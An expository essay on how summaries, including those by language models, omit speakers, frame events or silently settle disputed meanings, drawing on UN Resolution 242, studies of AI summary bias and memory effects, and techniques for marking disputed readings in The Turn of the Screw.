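Unlike a work by Kant, a law or treaty usually has many authors, who may have disagreed with one another when they approved it. Sometimes they choose a phrase because each side can read it differently. In a debate, the speakers' positions are usually clear enough, but there may be dozens of them, and a short summary can easily leave some out.

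Suppose a parliament debates a bill that requires landlords to give tenants "reasonable notice" before evicting them. A summary could go wrong in at least three ways:

- Omission: It leaves out the landlords' objections.
- Framing: It calls the bill a "crackdown on landlords", which fits the facts but invites readers to see the bill as a punishment.
- Fixing an open clause: It changes "reasonable notice" to "30 days' notice", although the drafters chose not to set a number.

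Researchers have measured omission and framing in actual summaries. The evidence about open clauses is less direct.

### Why drafters leave clauses open

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) explains that wording with several possible meanings can help a law pass, because each lawmaker can assume the meaning they prefer and be more willing to vote for the law. Open wording also lets a law cover situations nobody foresaw.

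The drawback is that somebody has to work out the meaning later. In the United States, agencies write detailed regulations, legislatures amend unclear laws, and courts follow earlier rulings. Courts can also strike down a criminal law too vague for people to know how to obey. A summarizer doesn't have these institutions' authority to settle what a clause means, but it does need to account for what they have decided. If a court has ruled that "reasonable notice" means at least 30 days, a summary that repeats the phrase without the ruling makes the law look more open to interpretation than it is.

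Open wording can also cause problems. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Quebec's 1995 referendum on sovereignty, which failed by about one percentage point. The question left real doubt about what a Yes vote would have authorized. A summary that shortened it to "Should Quebec leave Canada?" would have hidden that doubt from voters.

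### Resolution 242 and a missing "the"

One of the most disputed clauses in diplomacy is in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 242* (1967). In the Six-Day War of June 1967, Israel captured the Sinai Peninsula, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Golan Heights. That November, the Council unanimously adopted the resolution, a British draft that set out principles for a lasting peace. These included "withdrawal of Israel armed forces from territories occupied in the recent conflict" and the right of every state in the area to live "within secure and recognized boundaries".

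In the withdrawal clause of UN Security Council Resolution 242, the English text has neither "the" nor "all" before "territories". The equally official French text has "retrait des forces armées israéliennes des territoires occupés". Because "des" is a contraction of "de" and "les", the natural translation is "from the occupied territories", which suggests all of them. Fanack's *UNSC Resolution 242* reports that Israel reads the English text as not requiring withdrawal from all the territory, while almost all other UN members think the clause covers all of it.

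Lynk's *Conceived in Law* describes a three-way debate over whether the resolution calls for complete withdrawal, allows minor border changes, or lets Israel keep some of the land.

| Position | Main support | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Israel should withdraw from all the territories | The French text, and a preamble that calls acquiring territory by war inadmissible | Other drafts included "all", and the one the Council adopted did not |
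| The two sides may agree on minor border changes | The phrase "secure and recognized boundaries" | The resolution never mentions border changes |
| Israel may keep some of the territories | The missing "the" and "all" | The preamble |

The open wording seems to have helped the draft pass in the way He and colleagues describe. Two days before the vote, the Soviet delegation told the UN Security Council that the key question was withdrawal from all the Arab territories. The record of the final meeting shows that India's representative interpreted the British draft as requiring that, without ruling out mutual border adjustments. Lord Caradon, the British representative, then said that each delegation spoke only for itself and that only the resolution would bind them. Every Council member voted for it. George Brown, then British foreign secretary, later wrote that it could not have passed with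 either "the" or "all" in it.

Some lawyers deny that the clause is open to interpretation. In the 2002 article *Resolution 242*, McHugo compares it to a park notice that requires owners to keep dogs on the lead near ponds. The notice doesn't include the word "all", but nobody would think it applied only to some dogs. McHugo also points out that the resolution affirms freedom of navigation "through international waterways in the area", which nobody takes to mean only some of them. By McHugo's count, ten of the Council's 15 members stated or implied during the debate that Israel had to withdraw completely, and none of the other five argued for a partial withdrawal.

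These arguments are good but not decisive. The park notice differs from the resolution because nobody negotiated over whether to put "all" in it. McHugo counts Britain among the ten mainly because of what he infers from Caradon's speeches. Argentina, also among the ten, told the Council that it would have preferred a clearer text with "all the territories", which suggests that it found the adopted wording less definite.

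Dore Gold, a former Israeli ambassador to the UN whom McHugo quotes, also thought the clause had "no ambiguity", but he read it the opposite way. He argued that the Soviet Union had tried and failed to add "all", so the Council must have meant less than all the territories. An analysis from JCFA, an Israeli research institute, likewise concludes that the Council did not ask for withdrawal from all the territories, but adds that the parties should settle the borders by negotiation. Even describing the clause as "deliberately ambiguous" in a summary would therefore mean taking a position, since lawyers on both sides think its meaning is clear.

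A summarizer could easily take a side in this dispute by accident. "Israel should withdraw from the territories it occupied" is smoother English than the original, and a copy editor might add the "the" for that reason alone. A model working from the French text would have good grounds for including it. Two careful summaries of the same resolution could therefore differ on its most disputed point because one was based on the English text and the other on the French.

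A summary can also change the meaning by changing the verb. The Council affirmed that a lasting peace "should include" both Israeli withdrawal and an end to all claims of belligerency. "The Council ordered Israel to withdraw" is stronger than that, and it leaves out what the Council expected of Israel's neighbors. Quoting the clause and mentioning the dispute would avoid these problems. The same approach would suit the resolution's phrase "just settlement of the refugee problem", since justice is an essentially contested concept.

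### Who gets left out of a debate?

A summary of that Council meeting would also need to attribute each position to the right country. Reporting that "the Council wanted Israel to leave all the territories" would present India's understanding as every member's.

Standard scores can fail to reflect this kind of mistake. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, illustrate this with a debate in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls the idea a waste of money and Ringo would rather buy pastries. They scored four summaries with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of the words in two texts. They then scored the same summaries one speaker at a time.

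| Summary | Score for the whole debate | Average score per speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's opinions swapped | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Accurate paraphrase | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The summary with swapped opinions scores well above the accurate paraphrase when the whole debate is scored together. Scoring by speaker reverses the order, but the paraphrase leads by only 0.06. A low score in this study may therefore sometimes reflect a model's different wording rather than a misrepresentation of someone's views.

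To score a speaker, a separate model, Qwen3, read only the summary and extracted everything attributed to that speaker. Cunningham and colleagues then compared the extract with the original speech. Recall measured how much of the speech appeared in the extract, and precision measured how much of the extract the speech supported. They use recall to measure inclusion bias, the systematic omission of certain groups, and precision to measure hallucination bias, the systematic misrepresentation of certain groups. Three experts checked Qwen3's extracts for 30 speakers and judged 96% of them accurate.

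The study covered 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates held in 2005 and 2006. It used older debates because the Parliament stopped publishing official translations of its transcripts after that parliamentary term. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and two small open-weight models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, summarized every debate from both the English translation and the original multilingual transcript.

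Each model used four methods. The first was a single pass, and the second added an instruction to give every speaker equal attention. In the third, the model summarized each speech under fixed headings, such as issue, position, argument and proposal, and then merged the results. The fourth added a stage to the third, in which the model summarized all the positions together, then all the arguments and so on, before writing the final summary.

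Speaking order had the largest effect. The table shows predicted scores for speakers at the start, middle and end of a debate, calculated from the study's published regression coefficients.

| Model | Single pass: start | Middle | End | Two-stage merging: start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
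| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

In a single pass, Claude Sonnet 4 represented the first speaker much better than anyone in the middle. The two small models left out many of the middle speakers. GPT-5 came closest to representing all speakers equally.

Telling the models to give everyone equal attention did not significantly reduce the effect of speaking order. Two-stage merging did, but partly by representing the first speakers less well. Merging can cause problems with disputed texts because it hides the original wording from the model. It probably helps here because each speech is a natural unit with an identifiable author, unlike an arbitrary quarter of a novel.

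Merging didn't remove the other differences. Speakers of languages with less online text tended to get lower scores than English speakers, even when the models worked from the official translations. The summarizers aren't necessarily the cause, because the translations may have lost some of the meaning and the scoring model may handle those languages poorly.

The Claude models' summaries represented left-of-center parties better than others, and so did Phi-4's once merging had reduced the effect of speaking order. The advantage was mainly in recall, meaning that the summaries included more of what these parties said. The evidence that other parties were omitted rather than misrepresented is a little weaker than it looks, because the team gave a perfect precision score to any speaker whom a summary left out completely. A party whose speakers were often left out would therefore seem to be represented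 very accurately.

### When the facts are right but the wording takes a side

McHugo calls the view that Israel may keep some territory "the Right-wing Interpretation", but acknowledges that it also appears to be official Israeli policy. A summary that repeats this label without attributing it to McHugo could report the argument accurately and still encourage readers to reject one side.

Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, studied how 27 summarization models framed BBC news articles in 15,499 summaries. In one example, a person wrote that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in burgers and sausages on sale in South Africa. A model wrote instead that the country had been "hit by a growing scandal". Both versions could be true, but "scandal" adds a judgment about the events.

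Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed, meaning it favored an identifiable interpretation through its wording, emphasis, omissions or claims about who was responsible. A linguistics expert also labeled 320 of the summaries, consulting a second expert about uncertain cases. Agreement between the experts and the models was 0.62, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The team used the experts' labels to correct the models' votes. The experts agreed with 77.8% of the "framed" votes, and judged 16.3% of the summaries voted "not framed" to be framed. So if the models called 60 out of 100 summaries framed, the corrected estimate would be 60 × 0.778 + 40 × 0.163, or about 53.

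By this measure, people framed about 53% of their summaries of political news and 31% of those about health and science. Nearly all of the larger models, such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama, framed political news more often than people did, and many also exceeded the human rate for health and science. Smaller models often fell below that rate, but some of their summaries may have been too poorly written to convey any interpretation. Models trained on this collection of BBC summaries had framing rates roughly 8 to 19 percentage points lower than the same models without that training.

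The comparison with people is less certain than the percentages make it appear. The experts labeled only summaries by models, so the correction assumes that the voting models make the same mistakes with human writing. Length could also matter, because a longer text has more room for a loaded word. Framed texts averaged 147 words and the others 83, but the correlation between length and framing was weak. The summarizers, which include GPT-2 and GPT-3, are also old.

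More fundamentally, the labels cover only the summaries, not the articles. A politician's speech is usually full of framing, and a good summary should convey some of it. "The minister called the protest a riot" attributes the framing to the minister, while "the minister condemned the riot" states it as fact. A single label for whether a summary contains framing might not distinguish the two.

### Measuring how open a rule is

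Dong and colleagues measure a rule's ambiguity by how much people disagree about its consequences. Their measure, DELTA, covers both ambiguity and vagueness, because either can make people disagree about how to apply a rule.

The method starts with a set of cases to which the rule might apply. For each case, every rater says whether the rule permits it and whether the rule prohibits it. The rater's answers get a value of 1 if the case is permitted and not prohibited, 0 if it is prohibited and not permitted, and 0.5 for any other combination, such as neither permitted nor prohibited.

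The disagreement about a case is 4 × m × (1 − m), where m is the average of the raters' values. It is 0 when everyone is certain of the same answer and 1 when m is 0.5. The DELTA score is the average disagreement over all cases.

Dong and colleagues' method could also be used to compare a clause with a summary of it, though they did not test summaries. Here is how that might work for Resolution 242, with invented ratings for the original clause and for a summary that inserts "all".

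| Case | Clause: average rating | Clause: disagreement | Summary: average rating | Summary: disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel keeps everything it captured | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Israel keeps part of the West Bank without an agreement | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.36 |
| Israel and Jordan agree to exchange small areas | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.7 | 0.84 |
| DELTA score | | 0.45 | | 0.40 |

The two scores are close, but the average hides two changes. The summary has largely settled the main dispute, over whether Israel can keep land without an agreement, and has made exchanges of land more doubtful. Disagreement scores for individual cases can also mislead. Average ratings of 0.2 and 0.8 both give a disagreement score of 0.64, so a summary could reverse what most people think a rule permits without changing the score. An evaluator would need to compare the average ratings for each case.

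The measure also counts a rule's silence on a case as ambiguity. If a school bans using AI for homework, the raters may all agree that the rule doesn't address a student who uses AI to quiz herself. Each rater would get a value of 0.5, and the disagreement would be 1, the maximum, even though they all gave the same answers. A summarizer should leave this gap in the rule unfilled.

Recruiting raters is expensive, so the team also built an automatic version. GPT-5 generates the cases and describes people with a stake in the rule, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answers as each of them.

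To check the automatic score against human judgment, the team wrote 20 versions of a university policy on speech and took 20 cases from real campus controversies. For each policy, 30 American adults, split evenly between Democrats, Republicans and independents, judged all the cases. The automatic and human rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.48, where 1 would mean identical rankings. That is a moderate result from one topic and 20 policies. Asking a model how ambiguous each policy was worked considerably worse.

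In another test, the team wrote ten policies that should produce agreement and ten that should produce disagreement, regardless of how decisive they sounded. DELTA ranked the first ten as the least ambiguous, while models asked directly about ambiguity ranked the 20 policies in nearly the opposite order. The team designed this test to expose the weakness of direct questions, so it doesn't show how often such questions fail in practice. But it suggests that a model may answer wrongly if asked whether a clause is open to interpretation before summarizing it.

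Dong and colleagues also used DELTA to test whether ambiguous wording helps people agree. In four online public discussions, one about ride-hailing apps in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria, more ambiguous proposals did not win more support across opposing groups. Among statements that an AI system wrote to help small groups in Britain find common ground, the more ambiguous ones got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more lukewarm ratings, but barely less opposition.

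This is some evidence against the usual explanation for open clauses, but only weak evidence against Brown's account of Resolution 242. Diplomats who need a text that no major power will veto have a stronger reason to accept an unclear phrase than members of the public do when rating proposals online. The team also used only automatic scores for these discussions and didn't check them against human raters.

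### Filling the gaps in a privacy policy

Privacy policies are full of wording that is open to interpretation, such as that a company "may" share data or will take "reasonable measures" to protect it. People increasingly ask models what this wording means. Dewri (2025), in *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents*, lists ways a model's explanation can go wrong. One is overstatement, where a model changes "might" or "could" to "must" or "will", or drops an exception. This can make a company's promises sound firmer than they are.

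Dewri then gave GPT-4o the privacy policy of the IEEE, an engineering association, and asked four questions about it.

| Question | What the policy provides | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|---|
| What might the IEEE share with third parties? | Examples in several sections, including card data, usage statistics and conference registrations | Mostly who receives the data and why, with few details of what it is |
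| Can I opt out of data collection? | Users can edit their data and unsubscribe from messages; it doesn't mention opting out of collection | Yes, by unsubscribing |
| Will the IEEE erase my data under European law? | A general promise to follow the law | Yes, followed by "you may have certain rights", with no mention of the legal exceptions |
| Why does the IEEE collect each kind of data? | No stated purpose for some kinds, such as emergency contacts | Plausible purposes, such as "ensuring your safety" |

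The answer about opting out is the most serious error, because someone might act on it. The policy doesn't address the question, but GPT-4o gave a definite answer. GPT-4o also added a purpose for collecting emergency contacts. That purpose is probably correct, but the IEEE never committed itself to it.

Small changes to the questions improved the answers. When Dewri asked only for purposes "explicitly stated" in the policy, GPT-4o reported that there were none for emergency contacts. When Dewri asked for a comprehensive answer about erasing data, GPT-4o explained the exceptions in European law. This made the answer more useful, but the explanation probably drew on the model's training data. An explanation that combines a policy with outside knowledge should make clear which statements come from the policy.

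These four examples come from one model and one policy, and they are answers to questions, not summaries. They show that such errors happen but not how often.

### Government trials with public consultations

Before changing a law, governments often ask the public for comments, and officials then have to summarize thousands of replies. The British government's Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to help. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, such as lip fillers.

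Consult generates a list of themes for each question and assigns every reply to the themes it mentions. According to UKAuthority's *i.AI claims early success for Consult AI tool*, Consult processed more than 2,000 replies to six open-ended questions. Scottish officials checked and refined the themes. Because this was the tool's first use, they also reviewed the replies and agreed with Consult's choices in most cases.

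Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* gives an F1 score of 0.76 for Consult, an AI tool that assigns themes to consultation responses. If wrong and missing themes were equally common, about a quarter of the themes Consult assigned were wrong, and it missed about a quarter of the correct ones. These errors had a negligible effect on the themes' overall ranking. The UK government's *Government-built "Humphrey" AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* describes plans to use Consult more widely, in the hope of saving officials 75,000 days of manual work.

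The result is encouraging for officials who want to know which concerns are most common. It is weaker evidence that Consult represents every position fairly, because the most common themes would stay in the same order even if Consult missed an objection raised by only ten of 2,000 people.

Grouping replies by theme can also hide disagreement. DSIT's *Consult*, the official record of the tool, describes its method as topic modeling, which groups texts by subject. One reply might demand medical training for anyone who injects lip fillers and another might call that training unnecessary, but both are about the same subject. Unless officials define separate themes for the two positions, a summary could accurately report that hundreds of people were concerned about training without showing that they disagreed.

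## How do one-sided summaries affect readers?

A summary that takes one side of a dispute probably leads some readers to accept that side without realizing there is another, but nobody seems to have tested this with a disputed text. The closest evidence comes from experiments on how AI-generated text affects people's interpretations of poems, their memories and their opinions. There is also a theoretical argument about what people lose when a model answers an open question for them.

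### The green light in *The Great Gatsby*

In F. Scott Fitzgerald's 1925 novel *The Great Gatsby*, Jay Gatsby lives across the bay from Daisy Buchanan, whom he loved before she married someone else. At night he looks at the green light at the end of her dock. The light could represent Daisy, money, the past that Gatsby wants to recover, or, as the last page suggests, a future that people chase and never reach.

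Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who introduced the term "ambiguity collapse", describe how a tutoring chatbot from Khan Academy, an educational nonprofit, explained the green light in *The Great Gatsby*. It said the light "represents my yearning for the past and my hope to reunite with Daisy". The word "my" suggests that the chatbot was playing Gatsby. If so, the answer is more defensible than it looks, since Gatsby might well say that, and a character's opinion doesn't settle what a novel means. But a student could easily take it as the correct interpretation of the light.

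The paper uses this example to illustrate only one of the nine harms it describes, the loss of practice in interpreting, but the example also illustrates most of the others.

One-sided summaries can discourage readers from deliberating. A student who doesn't know what a symbol means has to compare several possibilities with the text, but a ready answer removes that need. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compare this to the effect of American law school rankings. Before the rankings became dominant, applicants spent a lot of time reading about schools and visiting them, which helped them work out what they wanted from a legal education. Later applicants could let the ranking decide which school was best. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also warn that authority over meaning could move from people who have to justify their interpretations, such as judges, to the companies that build models.

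One-sided summaries can also distort the reasons people act on. Suppose a school board wants a novel about wealth and class, and a member asks a chatbot to summarize *The Great Gatsby*. If the summary presents it as a love story, the member may vote against it without learning that many readers think it is about wealth and class. In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to find library books that a state law prohibited for depicting "sex acts". A yes-or-no answer would hide that the Bible is a borderline case. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think such users may need a short explanation of why a case is hard. They use the term "normative smuggling" for when a model replaces a user's criteria with different ones that look neutral.

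One-sided summaries can also harm the meanings that readers share. If a translator uses a model that gives an ambiguous phrase one meaning, later editions may copy that meaning until readers forget that the phrase was ambiguous. If chatbots told some students that the green light in *The Great Gatsby* is about Daisy and others that it is about money, the students might misunderstand one another in class. Ambiguous wording can also hold a group together. The slogan "We are the 99%" united people who were angry about debt, housing or wages, and a precise definition might have divided them. The open wording of Resolution 242 may have united the Security Council in the same way.

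The argument is hard to test because almost any pattern of answers could count as harmful. If models give different interpretations of the green light, people may misunderstand one another, and if they all give the same one, other readings may disappear. Gur-Arieh and colleagues would probably reply that in both cases a model has made a choice that nobody can see or challenge. That position is consistent, but the paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often any of this happens.

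Gur-Arieh and colleagues also accept that models often have to choose one meaning to be useful, and they object only when the choice causes one of the harms they list. Someone who has read *The Great Gatsby* and wants a quick reminder of the plot probably loses very little if a summary mentions only Daisy.

### One interpretation or three?

A randomized experiment on poetry suggests that if people lose something when a model gives them only one reading, giving them several may not help as much as expected.

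In *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?*, Zhi, Long and colleagues (2026) recruited 400 people in the United States, who each read three poems: Linda Pastan's "Love Poem", Marilyn Nelson's "Dusting" and Langston Hughes's "Theme for English B". After reading a poem alone, they had to identify a distinctive word or phrase, a line that revealed the poet's perspective and an element of style, such as repetition. They then explained in two or three sentences how each one contributed to the poem's meaning.

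One group worked without help. Another saw a single interpretation by GPT-4o below the poem. A third could read three interpretations, one visible from the start and two behind labeled buttons. Graders trained in English literature scored the explanations, and participants rated their own enjoyment and confidence. These are the average scores.

| | No AI | One interpretation | Three interpretations |
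|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation quality (1–5) | 1.65 | 2.52 | 2.25 |
| Writing quality (1–5) | 1.68 | 2.71 | 2.46 |
| Enjoyment (1–7) | 5.5 | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| Confidence (1–7) | 5.6 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

After adjusting for differences between poems and readers, Zhi and colleagues found that reading one interpretation of a poem raised the quality of people's own interpretations by 0.87 points, while reading three raised it by 0.59. Reading one also increased enjoyment, but only among people who had never taken a college humanities course. Reading three had no significant effect on enjoyment overall, and it made people who had taken such a course less confident.

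In the group with one interpretation, about 15% of the answers were copied word for word from GPT-4o, and these averaged 3.56 for interpretation quality. Without them, the group's average would be about 2.32, still 0.67 above the group without AI. Word-for-word copying therefore explains only part of the improvement, although other participants reworded GPT-4o's ideas.

People with access to three interpretations looked only at the one already on the screen in 42% of cases and at all three in 46%. Some found the extra material discouraging. One participant wrote that the AI had answered in such depth that "there was not anything else for me to say", and another called it "a threat that I had to do better than".

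In the group with three interpretations, people who looked only at the visible one averaged 1.91 for interpretation quality, compared with 2.52 in the group that had only one. Zhi and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of further interpretations may have discouraged them. People who didn't click the buttons to see the others may instead have been less interested in the task from the start. But that wouldn't explain why the group with three interpretations did worse overall, because participants were assigned to groups at random.

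These results complicate the case for listing several readings of a disputed text. Suppose 100 people ask about the ghosts in *The Turn of the Screw* and receive three readings in the same layout, with the ghost reading on top. If they behaved like the participants in this study, 42 would see only the ghost reading. Some of the others might feel less able to form their own view.

But the results may not apply directly to summaries. GPT-4o wrote interpretations of short poems that the participants had just read, while many people read a summary because they don't plan to read the original. The three interpretations were also compatible, since each explained the effect of different features of the poem. One might discuss the phrase "dangerous banks" in Pastan's poem and another its rhythm.

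The ghosts in *The Turn of the Screw* can't be both real and imaginary, so someone who sees both readings learns that the story's meaning is disputed. The graders, however, scored only how well people explained a poem's style, which a person could do very well without knowing that anyone reads the poem differently.

### Misleading summaries and memory

A bad summary can also affect people who already know the original. Sim, Eiger and Kohno studied this in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026), using short animated videos of a car accident. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes two almost identical 25-second clips in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian, who gets up and walks over to the driver.

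The researchers first asked ChatGPT and Gemini to summarize the clips. Of the 20 summaries, 19 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, the summaries left out about half of the central events.

In the experiment that followed, described in Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), researchers showed 331 people a clip in which the junction had either a stop sign or a yield sign. Between 24 and 48 hours later, the participants read a summary that was either accurate or contained false details, and then took a memory test. Those who had read an accurate summary were right 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those who had read a misleading one. The odds of a correct answer were therefore about six times as high after an accurate summary.

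The researchers told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a person had. This made no difference to how many false details they accepted. Participants who trusted AI less or were more familiar with it didn't accept fewer false details either.

Earlier research found a similar effect on memory for things people had read, which is closer to reading a book. According to Deccan Herald's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it*, people who received misleading AI summaries or chats remembered less of the true information they had read and were less confident about what they remembered correctly. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that even slight misinformation in a conversation with a chatbot produced more false memories. That study tested people immediately, so the accident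 experiment, which included a delay, better matches the situation of someone who reads a summary of a book they finished earlier.

This is strong evidence that a wrong summary can change what people remember, but only indirect evidence about disputed readings, because whether the junction had a stop sign is a matter of fact, while competent readers disagree about whether James's ghosts are real. A fair memory test about *The Turn of the Screw* could ask only about events, such as whether Mrs. Grose sees anybody at the lake. Someone who read the novella last year and then reads that "two ghosts haunt Bly" may misremember Mrs. Grose as seeing Miss Jessel too, which would remove one of the main reasons to doubt the governess. This effect is plausible, but no one has tested it.

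The experiment was also about false details, while the most striking problem with the real summaries was omission, so it doesn't show whether people forget an event because a summary leaves it out. The participants had all seen the accident themselves, whereas someone who knows a book only from a summary has no memory of the original to compare it with.

### Opinions after a slanted summary

A summary that silently settles a dispute often contains no false details, but a study of summaries of historical events suggests that an accurate summary can still change readers' minds through its framing. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes how researchers compared people who read a short AI-generated summary of an event with people who read a Wikipedia summary of it. The AI summaries changed readers' political attitudes even though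 they were factually accurate. Summaries with a conservative framing made readers' opinions more conservative overall.

Karell, one of the researchers, was a little surprised to find any effect and thought it probably depended on having chosen unfamiliar events. Karell would have expected no effect for a well-known event such as the September 11 attacks, because many people already have firm opinions about it. If the same is true of books, a one-sided summary of James's novella would have little influence on critics but much more on people who had never heard of it, who are also the most likely to depend on a summary.

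Readers may not notice how a one-sided summary influences them. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized experiment with 278 people who saw AI summaries and user reviews of products. Both affected their opinions, and negative summaries had a larger effect than positive ones. Participants said they preferred the user reviews, but they often underestimated how much the summaries had swayed them.

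The poetry experiment suggests the same thing. People given one interpretation said in 55% of cases that they hadn't used it, yet their explanations in those cases averaged 2.19, compared with 1.65 in the group without AI. They may have learned from the interpretation without realizing it, or they may have been better readers who didn't want help.

Slanted summaries of reviews can have a large effect on readers. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports a study in which 83.7% of people would buy a product after reading a positive AI summary of its reviews, compared with 52.3% after reading the original reviews. Choosing a product is very different from deciding what a novel means, but in both cases a summary can reduce mixed opinions to one.

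None of these studies measured what people believe about a disputed text after reading a one-sided summary of it. An experiment could do this fairly cheaply. Researchers could recruit people who don't know *The Turn of the Screw* and give each of them one of three summaries: one that treats the ghosts as real, one that treats them as delusions, or one that says only what the governess reports. The researchers would then ask two questions:

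- How likely is it that the ghosts are real in the story?
- Do careful readers of the story disagree about this?

A person might be 90% sure that the ghosts are real and still know that some critics disagree. Another might be only 60% sure but assume that anyone who read the whole book would know the answer. The second person is worse informed about the dispute, but a study that measured only belief in the ghosts would not detect this difference. Another group could read the novella before the summary, which would show whether a one-sided summary also affects people who know the text.

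### Are models any worse than study guides?

Study guides explained the green light to students long before chatbots existed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that people and institutions often settle ambiguous questions, but give three reasons for treating models differently.

They point out that models are cheap and always available, so people bring all sorts of questions to the same system, and any tendency to settle those questions affects a huge number of people. This changes little for famous books, since a popular study guide or Wikipedia article already gives all its readers the same reading. Scale matters more for texts that have no study guide, such as a company's privacy policy or the thousands of lesser-known books for which Project Gutenberg now provides automatic summaries.

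They also think that people are "perhaps" more likely to treat a model's output as the final answer, whereas they would use another person's answer as a starting point for their own thinking. The evidence for this is weak. The contrast is more plausible with a friend or a teacher than with an encyclopedia, which people consult because they want an answer. In the accident experiment, people accepted as many false details from a supposed human writer as from an AI. The history study found that AI summaries affected attitudes differently from Wikipedia's, but differences in wording could explain that without any special trust in machines.

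Their remaining reason is that institutions usually settle meaning through recognizable procedures. A court publishes its reasoning under the judges' names, and the losing side can often appeal. Chatbots do differ from Wikipedia in this respect. Anyone can check a Wikipedia article's sources, read its editing history and propose a correction that every later reader will see. If a chatbot tells a student that the green light simply means Daisy, nobody else may ever see the answer or correct it.

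Study guides fall somewhere in between. Readers can't appeal to the publisher, but a teacher can look up a guide's interpretation and argue with it in class. Readers can also compare competing guides, while competing chatbots may offer less variety than their number suggests because they tend to give similar answers. And a guide may cover a dispute that readers didn't ask about, as SparkNotes does by discussing Edmund Wilson's essay on Henry James.

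People can ask a chatbot for other interpretations, which they can't do with a printed guide. But someone who has read only a one-sided summary may not know that other interpretations exist.

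## How should a summary signal that a reading is disputed?

Readers who have never heard of a dispute won't ask about it, so a summary has to tell them. That can take one extra word or several sentences.

### Six techniques and what they cost

The table applies six techniques to sentences about *The Turn of the Screw*. The last column shows how many words each one adds.

| Technique | Instead of | Write | Words added |
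|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to what the text states | Miles dies of fright | Miles's heart stops | −1 |
| Mark an inference | The school expelled Miles for things he said | The school probably expelled Miles for things he said | 1 |
| Attribute a claim | Miss Jessel appears by the lake | The governess says Miss Jessel appears by the lake | 3 |
| Name the rival readings | Two ghosts haunt Bly | Two ghosts haunt Bly, or the governess imagines them | 5 |
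| Say who holds them | Two ghosts haunt Bly | Oliver Evans thought the ghosts were real, and Edmund Wilson thought the governess imagined them | 11 |
| Point to the passages | Two ghosts haunt Bly | The governess's description of Quint (chapter V) suggests real ghosts, but Mrs. Grose sees nobody at the lake (chapter XX) | 16 |

Keeping to the text often makes a sentence shorter, because summarizers tend to settle disputed questions by adding details. Here, the summarizer added "of fright" as an explanation. Keeping to the text works badly when the narrator's reliability is disputed. The governess writes that Miss Jessel stood on the opposite bank, and a summary that followed her wording would also state that the ghost was there.

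Attribution solves that problem, but some verbs can cast doubt on the speaker. Wikipedia's style manual warns that "claimed" can do this and recommends plain verbs such as "said" and "wrote". Even "says" may sound skeptical if the summary uses it only for the governess. A summarizer can reduce this effect by attributing other witnesses' accounts too, for example by writing that Mrs. Grose "says she sees nobody".

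A word like "probably" marks a claim as an inference, in this case from Miles's admission that he "said things" at school. The word is useful only if it is rare, because readers can't pick out the real disputes in a summary that hedges everything.

A newcomer can't learn what the dispute is about from any of these shorter techniques. Someone who reads "the governess says Miss Jessel appears" could easily take it for ordinary storytelling. Naming the rival readings fixes this and takes about five words. The names are best placed in the same sentence as the disputed claim, since many people in the poetry experiment never opened the interpretations behind a button.

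Naming critics lets readers look up what they argued, which is why Wikipedia's editors discourage vague phrases like "some critics think." But a name like Edmund Wilson's means little to readers who don't know it, so a short summary of a novel should usually use the space for something else. Who holds each reading matters much more in a summary of a treaty or UN resolution, because governments act on their readings. Someone reading about Resolution 242 needs to know that Israel holds one reading and most other UN members another.

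Pointing to passages takes the most effort, but it lets readers judge for themselves. Most people could read chapters V and XX in about 15 minutes. An editor should check any references that a model supplies, because an invented chapter number makes an unverified claim look verified.

An editor could find the sentences that need this treatment by running the Ambiguity Rewrite Metric on a draft and ignoring the many unnecessary changes.

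### The same story in 40 words and in 144

Here is a 40-word summary that settles the main dispute without saying so:

> Two orphans at a country house fall under the influence of a dead valet and a dead governess. Their new governess sees the ghosts and fights for the children, but the boy dies of shock as she drives one away.

It presents the ghosts as real, the children as under their influence and the boy's death as the result of shock. Critics dispute the first two, and James never states the third. This version is the same length:

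> A governess caring for two orphans at a country house says she sees a dead valet and her dead predecessor, and believes they want the children. The boy dies in her arms. Critics disagree about whether the ghosts are real.

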